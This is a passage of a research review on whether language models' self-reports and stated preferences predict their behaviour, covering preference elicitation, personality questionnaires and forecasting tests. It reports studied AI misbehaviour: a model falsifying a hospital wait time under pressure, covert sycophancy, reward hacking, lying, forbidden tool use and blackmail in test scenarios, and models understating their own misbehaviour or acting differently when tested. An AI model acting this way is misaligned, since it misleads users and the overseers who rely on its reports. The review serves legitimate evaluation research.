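Strengths of 9 for the poem, 3 for the bug and 1 for the list fit these choices exactly. The poem should beat the bug 9 times in 12 and the list 9 times in 10. Researchers often convert strengths to Elo scores, the scale used to rate chess players, by multiplying their base-10 logarithms by 400. The poem scores 191 points more than the bug, and the bug 191 points more than the list.

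The method will produce scores even if the model has no consistent ranking. If the model chose the poem over the bug, the bug over the list and the list over the poem, each 75% of the time, the best fit would give all three the same score. The model would look indifferent, although it had a clear favourite in every pair. Researchers can detect such cycles by counting them or by checking whether the scores predict choices left out of the fitting.

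Researchers also have to vary the order of the options. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice 78% of the time when the two options were swapped. Most of its choices therefore depended on where an option appeared in the prompt, and researchers who always used the same order would have mistaken this for a preference.

### Preferences that predict advice

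Slama and colleagues tested five unnamed models on 72 possible recipients of a donation. They asked each model for its preference in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores. Separately, they asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients in a single reply.

The two rankings had a rank correlation, calculated from each recipient's place in the order instead of its score, of 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers also asked the models to list the recipients alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences, so they weren't just repeating a default order.

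In new conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from this advice correlated with the models' stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. The prompts didn't tell the models to follow their own preferences, but the pairwise prompt called the decision subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

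These correlations are very high, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, so Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect how well a model performs. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient.

Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, but it was statistically significant in only one of two question sets. Two others showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

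On longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, the researchers found no effect in any model. They used only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and acknowledge they could have missed a small effect.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort on work that can vary much more in quality. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of a given nationality or adopting a particular policy. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

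The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave the same task twice, once with an outcome the model had ranked in its top third and once with one from its bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

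The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt. These are the shares of comparisons that the version named first won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Share won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

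The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the high-ranked outcome. The plea had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Larger differences in ranking didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote didn't help on essays, the one task where the researchers tried it. The plea had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, but a high-ranked outcome did no better than that prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best for both outcomes.

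This result doesn't show that the models misreported their preferences. A model that says it would rather save pandas than tigers is reporting which it would choose, and in this experiment such answers predicted similar choices well. It hasn't said that it would write a better essay for pandas, so a mediocre essay doesn't contradict its answer. To detect a false report, researchers would need to ask the model whether the outcome would affect its work, then compare its answer with the work it produces.

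The experiment is better evidence that saving pandas isn't one of the model's goals. On Stalnaker's account of desire, a model that wants pandas saved and believes a better essay would save them should be disposed to write one. The plea shows that this model can. But it might not believe the sponsor is real or expect extra effort to affect the result.

The model might also have learned to work equally hard for any acceptable cause, just as a doctor can like some patients more than others but treat them all equally well. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may keep their preferences from affecting their work. The poorer work for harmful causes would fit this explanation, since models have probably learned to treat harm as an exception.

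Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the quality of a model's writing, but the donation advice shows that a preference can affect which option a model recommends even if it doesn't improve the model's essays.

### What lies behind the choices

Some internal states influence a model's choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked models to write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the model process this text again while they added a positive or negative emotional direction to its activations during the passages about one zone, and they stopped steering before the model chose where to continue. In five of the seven models, more positive steering reliably made the model favour that zone more, even though the text stayed the same.

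The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Steering also had a similar effect on the model's predictions of which zone someone who had visited neither would choose. The models therefore seem to have stored something about the zone rather than about their own feelings there. Such a model could correctly report that it preferred Zone K7 while having information only about the zone, not about itself.

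In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that predicts and controls its choices between tasks. It still worked when they prompted the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's. A report that is accurate for the assistant may therefore be wrong for the same model playing another character.

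### When the two questions differ

A mismatch between statements and choices can also arise because the researcher has asked about two different things. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they endorsed a general principle, then gave them specific cases and counted how often they followed it. Their simplest measure is

deviation = |share of cases that follow the principle − share of answers that endorse it|

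A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten rewordings and follows it in five of ten cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of the prompts can't test whether a model knows its own preferences. GPT-4.1 answered yes to one about whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. When told it was Peter, it chose the more attractive partner, but when told it was Kate, it chose the richer one. The difference may reveal a gender stereotype, but the original question was about people in general, and the model made the choices as two invented characters.

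In another prompt, GPT-4.1 was asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It said yes and chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to avoid five, but wouldn't swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from the principle the model had endorsed, though its answer covered only sacrificing one life.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same case for both questions. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that funds three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when told that it was Dana, it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

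The model acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios used for this measure, and more often than in versions without the pressure. But that judgement was about what Dana should do, and wasn't a prediction of what the model itself would do.

The conditions also differed in that the model could reason before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes before acting, its actions moved closer to its judgements. The gap between judgement and action also depends on training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed it, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights, didn't.

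### Allowing a model to say "it depends"

Many of these experiments force the model to choose, even if it has no preference or thinks the answer depends on the circumstances. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters across 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity.

For stated preferences, they asked which of two values the model put first. For revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured different values. They then compared the two rankings under three sets of rules:

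- When the models had to choose a side in both tests, the correlation varied widely. It was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B.
- When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose for many models. Llama-3.1-405B's was about 0.7.
- When they could give these answers in both tests, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

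The correlation moves in both directions because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. Suppose a model strongly favours truthfulness over creativity but has no preference between privacy and justice. If it must choose between privacy and justice, its answer may depend on the wording, and that arbitrary answer will affect the ranking. Allowing it to answer "equal" makes the ranking depend more on the preferences it does have.

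Some models gave neutral answers to the dilemmas so often that too few decided choices remained to rank 16 values reliably. The resulting ranking may not match the stated one even if the model described its preferences correctly. A model that said "depends" both times answered consistently, but the correlation doesn't count this consistency.

Leaving out neutral answers can raise the correlation, but the higher correlation describes only the preferences that a model stated. On the questions about values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Gu and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to 84% of their general questions on average, and they left it out of the comparison.

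The rules can also change conclusions about which models are more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues found that, among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had higher correlations when only the questions about values allowed neutral answers. They found no clear relationship under the other two sets of rules.

A large gap between stated and revealed preferences shows that a model's answers under one set of rules are a poor guide to its choices under another, but not that the model has a settled preference and is wrong about it. A small gap may mean only that the researchers removed the hard comparisons.

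Sometimes a model may have no settled preference to report. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve of their models avoided risk when investing, but that the inferred preferences changed between prompts in ways that a fixed preference would not.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues didn't measure revealed preferences, because a model that chooses what to do in an imaginary car faces no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten developers had to do the tasks they chose.

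In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative tasks needed about the same amount of writing. This difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote some to elicit the kind of text models produce when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred these to the Quora questions.

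The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, enough to reduce a question's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 14%. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing a user by not taking the question. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would miss this behavior.

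A model's choice is more informative when the model has to do the task it chose, but this still differs from a person spending their own money. The only consequence for the model is which task it does next. That gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it prefers some tasks to others, which is part of what the experiment was meant to find out. The choices are still useful to a developer, who may want to know which tasks a model will avoid when it has an alternative.

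The models largely shared the same preferences. Any two models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79. Agreement was weaker for tasks from different industries, at around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all. Most models liked professional and technical work and disliked real estate.

Huang and colleagues found even closer agreement in their Reddit dilemmas, where the correlation between every pair of models was at least 0.99. Shared preferences make it easy to mistake general knowledge of language models for self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, answers about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself did.

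A better test of self-knowledge would focus on preferences that differ between models. Wang and colleagues found clearer differences when they gave the models tools and free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. But they did not test whether the models could have predicted these choices.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that in a study of 42 models by Ren and colleagues, the average correlation between self-reports and later pairwise choices between experiences was 0.47. The two measures agreed more closely in more capable models. The average correlation is moderate, and it leaves open whether the reports contained anything specific to each model.

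### Describing the trade-offs behind decisions

A model might predict its choices well but be unable to explain what they depend on. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe how they weigh different kinds of medical error. They gave four models information about patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate conversations, they asked the models for the probability that each patient had the illness.

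If a model puts the probability of illness at p, its options have these expected costs:

- Diagnosing the illness costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm.
- Ruling it out costs p × M, where M is the cost of missing an illness.
- Deferring has a fixed cost, D.

Suppose a model's stated trade-off is that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the penalty for a false alarm (F) is 1 and the penalty for a miss (M) is 10. For a patient with a 20% chance of being ill, diagnosing the illness has an expected penalty of 0.8 and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 2. If the model rules it out anyway, it isn't following its stated trade-off.

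Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's decisions to the costs that best explained them, allowing for some randomness. They also asked the models to state the costs themselves, both in general and for particular patients. They then calculated how many of the model's decisions each set of costs would have predicted:

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
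|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models often exaggerated how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. Poor medical knowledge can't explain the mismatch, because the researchers used each model's own probabilities.

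The fitted costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which provides little evidence of how they compare the two errors. The differences are still large, except for Llama, whose decisions were also the hardest to explain with any fixed set of costs.

When the researchers added the model's own probability to the prompt, the model deferred less and the trade-offs implied by its decisions changed. A report of the model's trade-offs could therefore be accurate for one version of the prompt and wrong for another.

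Babu and colleagues asked ten models for broader descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to other models to see whether they would make the same 110 choices as the model that wrote it. The researchers scored the match from 0 to 1. A fresh copy of the original model scored 0.979, while different models scored about 0.89 without any description.

The self-descriptions didn't improve the match on average, whether they were 100 or 2,000 words long. A list of the author's actual answers raised it to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the other models could imitate the author when they had the right information. Even the author's own match fell to 0.918 when it read its self-description before choosing.

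Babu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the descriptions are inaccurate. A true description can be too general to settle whether a headline should use a rounded figure or an exact one. Other descriptions, including some written by another model, were based on the author's recorded choices, and they didn't help on average either. The difficulty may therefore be in putting many small preferences into prose, which would be a problem even for a model that knew all of them.

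## Whether models' descriptions of their tendencies are about themselves

Developers often want to know about a model's broad tendencies, such as how cautious or honest it is. The simplest way to ask is with a questionnaire, and psychologists have already written many for people.

### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two such questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy.

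The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made answers to the questionnaires much steadier, with Big Five scores varying 40% less. But the steadier answers didn't predict what the models did. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When told to play an agreeable character, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

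The human pattern is an odd standard for a model, though. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, so Han and colleagues expected the same of models that called themselves agreeable. But those models never said they would give way, and might have meant only that they are polite, so the mismatch between their answers and their behavior is weak evidence that the answers were false.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, to avoid borrowing traits from human psychology. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the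 replies on the same five traits.

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings did contain some signal, because their average correlation with ratings by three language models acting as judges was 0.51. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness (roughly, how cautious a model is), but their correlation with self-reported guardedness was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-reports and human ratings, at 0.40, but with only 25 models, the true correlation could be zero. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the length of the models' replies.

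Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked the self-reports only against an automated judge could have concluded that they were fairly accurate.

Even a model with accurate self-knowledge could rank itself wrongly among 25 models if it didn't know how cautious the others were and used the rating scale differently from them. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing whether each model acted more on the statements it agreed with more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

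The rating scale may also be part of the problem. When Contreras replaced ratings with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' new ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating scale. The questionnaires may therefore measure how a model fills in questionnaires rather than its tendencies.

### Questions about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team that wrote *The Personality Illusion*, then tested whether its questions had been too general. They asked 11 models about a specific upcoming task, for example whether the models intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The models did the task either in the same conversation or in a separate one.

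| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the correlation averaged about 0.40 over the first three tasks, within the usual range for people's intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks.

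The average leaves out the results on implicit bias. Models made more stereotyped associations in runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a developer who relied on the stated intention would have been misled.

The same-conversation figures are also hard to interpret because a report can shape the behaviour it predicts. In each run, the questionnaire was about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The questions and the model's answers were still in the prompt when it did the task, and they could have acted as a weak instruction. A model that had just endorsed avoiding losses might then avoid them partly because it had said so.

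Kocielnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing matched runs with and without the questionnaire in the conversation. On sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both kinds of run (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Qwen 235B's behaviour was almost exactly reversed (−0.96). Moving the questionnaire changed the behaviour, so the 0.47 can't be evidence of a settled tendency that the models knew about.

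Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play tended to make their self-reports steadier, but didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

Developers usually ask a model about itself in one conversation and deploy it in others, so the separate-conversation figures matter more to them. Even the 0.53 for honesty may not reflect self-knowledge, because the matched runs had the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and an outsider who read it might have predicted the same differences between runs.

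### Nine tests with an outsider's forecast

Blandfort and Pawar compared self-reports with what an outsider could have said. They tested nine models, and counted three of them twice, with and without a little reasoning, to make 12. The models forecast how often they would do something in various situations, and the researchers measured how often they did it. The nine tests covered:

- bias in decisions about things like loans and parole
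- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy
- reward hacking, which here meant choosing an answer the model believed was wrong because it earned more points
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy as its customer-service agent
- passing the airline's customers on to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and other seriously harmful acts in a fictional company

The measured rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecast would not have a correlation of 1 with them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect:

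ceiling = √reliability

They used simulation to estimate reliability, which is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same rates. If reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. They left out any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, because a poor score there might only reflect noisy measurements.

They also estimated how much of a model's behaviour was particular to that model:

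model-specific share = 1 − (r / ceiling)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. If r is 0.54 and the ceiling is 0.9, r divided by the ceiling is 0.6, and the share is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.

The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because the models mostly did poorly in the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. A model with no self-knowledge could forecast its exam results well from general knowledge, so the airline test was better suited to detecting self-knowledge. These shares are upper limits, since a model may never be able to report some of what is particular to it.

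The researchers chose their prompts using part of each test and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored the forecasts once, on situations they had set aside. They didn't use the blackmail test to choose any prompts.

### One forecast of sycophancy

Their example uses Llama 3.3 70B and exam questions grouped by subject:

1. Llama answers 20 questions in a subject. The user then insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of Llama's right answers that it abandons.
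2. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this situation and ask in how many of 100 cases Llama would change its answer. It answers 0 for every subject.
3. They then show Llama each exam question together with the user's objection, and ask how likely it is to give way. The average over the 20 questions is its forecast for the subject.
4. They repeat this for the other subjects and correlate the forecasts with the measured rates.

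The zeros in step 2 have no defined correlation with the measured rates, and the forecasts in step 3 have a correlation of 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave way predicts Llama's rates better, with a correlation of 0.37, and it doesn't require asking Llama anything.

These are the averages across all the models and tests:

| Forecast | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
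|---|---|---|
| Model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Same model's answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Even when models were shown the exact questions, their descriptions of their own behaviour typically reached only 27% of the noise ceiling. The average of the other models' measured behaviour correlated at 0.53 with a model's own. That correlation reflects how much the models have in common, so a model's descriptions could fall short of it and still contain information specific to that model.

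### Taking the model out of the question

In the generic-subject control (second row of the table), the researchers kept the information the same but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". This change should have made the answers less accurate if a model used information only it had when answering about itself. With the exact questions, the self-forecasts were 0.03 behind the generic ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 behind to 0.03 ahead. Any advantage from asking about the model itself was therefore small at best.

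The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers may overstate the evidence against self-knowledge, because averaging cancels some of each model's errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, scoring each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

One objection to the generic-subject control is that a model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself. Its general answers would then contain self-knowledge, so a match between them and its answers about itself would prove nothing. The preliminary data showed some sign of this. When the researchers asked a model to forecast another named model's results and showed it the exam questions, its forecasts fitted its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question may trigger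 some of the processing used to answer it, as in self-simulation.

When the researchers also removed "you" from the description of the situation, it still made no difference whether the final question was about the model or about AI agents in general. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model could simulate itself without the word "you". The comparison between 0.27 and 0.25 is a better answer, because forecasts that came from self-simulation should fit the model's own behaviour best, whoever the question was about.

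Models also had no special advantage in predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When the researchers showed models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict their rates in others, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from the same records had a correlation of 0.28. Sonnet might be better at reading records, so the researchers also had six smaller models read each other's. These models predicted other models' behaviour about as well (0.25) as their own (0.24).

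Most studies of stated preferences lack these comparisons. Slama and colleagues, for example, found that models' preferences among charities closely matched their advice to donors, but didn't test whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice just as well.

### The signal that is left

A model's forecasts could still contain a little information specific to that model. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a partial correlation, which measures how well the forecasts track a model's behaviour after removing what the other models' average behaviour predicts. For example, if Llama gives way in law more often than that average would suggest, an unusually high forecast for law would raise its partial correlation.

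Forecasts from a description had a partial correlation of 0.04, which could easily be chance. Forecasts from the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), most of which came from the tests of bias and sycophancy.

This small signal is probably real, but it may not be self-knowledge. A model might predict that an AI agent would give way on a question because the question is easy to argue about. If that prediction happened to fit the model's own behavior but did not show in the other models' average, it would look like self-knowledge.

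In a more direct test, the researchers took the difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI agents in general, and compared it with the difference between the model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour. If asking about "you" brought out anything specific to the model, the two differences should have been correlated. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

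These results concern tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to have randomly chosen preferences and found that the models could report them. The models couldn't have inferred these preferences from general knowledge, so models can sometimes report something specific to themselves.

### Answers that flatter the model

Correlations don't show whether a model gets the overall level right. Llama's zeros for sycophancy missed the differences between subjects and were also too low.

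Models gave more flattering forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. They also forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves.

A flattering forecast isn't always less accurate than the general one. These are the average errors in percentage points for forecasts from a description, where a minus sign means that the forecast was too low:

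| Test | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

On average, the models predicted their own reward hacking about right but predicted far too much of it for AI agents in general. Over all nine tests, asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7. But individual forecasts about agents in general missed by 27 points on average, compared with 25 for forecasts about the model itself, because they were more often too high.

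The wording of a question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the same description ended with a question about AI agents in general. The models tended to treat the first question as one about policy ("I would not") and the second as a request for an estimate.

Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explained that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points.

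Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models have the information but withhold it, using a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model is given a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would show. By comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour, a researcher can estimate the rate of that behaviour without the model reporting it directly. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This is evidence against hidden knowledge, but the researchers accept that they can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

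### Frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar's results did not clearly show that more capable models know themselves better. They compared the six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four tests that didn't involve long tasks. When the models were given only a description, the frontier models' forecasts were 0.02 better, with a confidence interval from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better. When given the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32.

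The interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Among the 12 entries, models that did better on the exam questions also tended to give better self-reports (correlation 0.48). With so few entries, this could be chance.

The improvements that did appear weren't specific to models' predictions about themselves. Frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Reasoning before answering improved two of the three frontier models' forecasts about themselves when they saw the exact questions, but it improved those two models' forecasts about AI agents in general at least as much.

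### Training that moves the target

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. In a typical example, the model was given a group of yes-or-no questions and had to predict how many of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes". The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured.

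Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a model answers "yes" 40 times in 100 and is trained to report "40". If the training also raises its rate to 55, the report is false. The researchers could start again from the original model and train it to report "55", but this might move the rate to 60. They need a fixed point, which is a description that is still true after the model has been trained to give it.

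The researchers measured how much more often each model admitted to a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" instead of "no". Training shifted this difference by an average of 5 percentage points in Gemma and 27 in Llama.

Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by making it behave more like other models. On the bias test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the other models' average behaviour also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, which leaves 0.29 that could be self-knowledge. For the other three models, the remainder was between 0.07 and 0.14. There was no consistent gain on exam accuracy or sycophancy.

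The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which teaches a model to predict features of its next reply. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its forecasts of its own rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that this is because no single pass through the network contains a rate across many situations, so the model has to memorise the rate for each kind of question.

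### What the tests could miss

All nine tests are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. That should have made forecasting easier, but the forecasts were still poor. A bigger weakness is that each correlation is based on only 7 to 33 situations, so the averages are much more trustworthy than the result for any one model on any one test.

The long tasks are also a less fair test of self-knowledge. In the airline test, a model made its forecast after seeing only the start of the task, not what the customer would say over the next 40 steps, so it might forecast badly because it couldn't foresee the conversation. This is unfortunate because behaviour was most specific to each model in the airline test.

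A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, so a forecast that is accurate for real use could look wrong in the experiment. This could help explain the weak correlations. It doesn't explain the understatement well, because a model that behaved better during the test should have done less harm than it forecast, and most models did more.

The method doesn't count accurate denials in a model's favor. Every model denied that it would use a forbidden tool, and GPT-5.5's denial was correct in the situations set aside for scoring, where it never used one. But a rate that is always 0 can't be correlated with anything, so the researchers had to leave that result out. They had to leave out the blackmail results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 for the same reason. A model's statement that it would never use a forbidden tool is little help in identifying a safe model,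 because models that did use them said the same thing. The study doesn't show that the statement is false when a safe model makes it.

Testing a model on similar scenarios isn't an easy substitute for asking it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each test, then measured behaviour in them. The rates in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the rates in the real tests. The correlation was much higher for the blackmail test, at 0.56, and none of the ways of asking worked well on that test.

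### People and their observers

Psychologists found a similar pattern in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their behaviour by relying on a theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing their own thinking.

*The limits of introspection* summarises an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. Participants who had memorised words such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson asked the participants which words had affected their answers, and asked outside observers to guess. The observers' guesses closely matched what the participants believed, but had no relation to which words actually had an effect.

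The observers served the same purpose as the other models in Blandfort and Pawar's controls. However, the participants were explaining something they had already done, while the models were forecasting rates. The results also differed in one respect, since participants and observers were both wrong, whereas models that saw the exact questions had some success at predicting both themselves and each other.

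Nisbett and Wilson also looked at whether people's reports match their behaviour. In one experiment they reviewed, some participants were given only a weak reason to accept more electric shocks. They learned faster in the second round and had a smaller physical reaction to the shocks than participants given a good reason, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson asked researchers in the area for the correlations between reports and behaviour, and the three who could supply them all had correlations close to zero.

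Psychologists have not settled how far these conclusions extend. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the earlier paper's legacy mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but had no experimental programme to continue its work.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people sometimes explain their own behavior correctly, when their general theory of why people act fits the case. Similarly, a model that describes AI assistants in general would be right about itself where it behaves like a typical assistant. It would be wrong about its unusual tendencies, which a developer can't learn about by asking another model.

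## Whether the two kinds of failure go together

To find out whether the language models that are worst at judging what they know also give the least accurate reports of their dispositions, researchers would have to score many models on both. They could score a model's judgment of its knowledge by how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC), and its disposition reports by the correlation between its forecasts of its own behavior and the measured rates of that behavior.

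They would also have to hold general ability constant, because more capable models might do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. A partial correlation does this:

partial r = (r_FD − r_FA × r_DA) / √[(1 − r_FA²) × (1 − r_DA²)]

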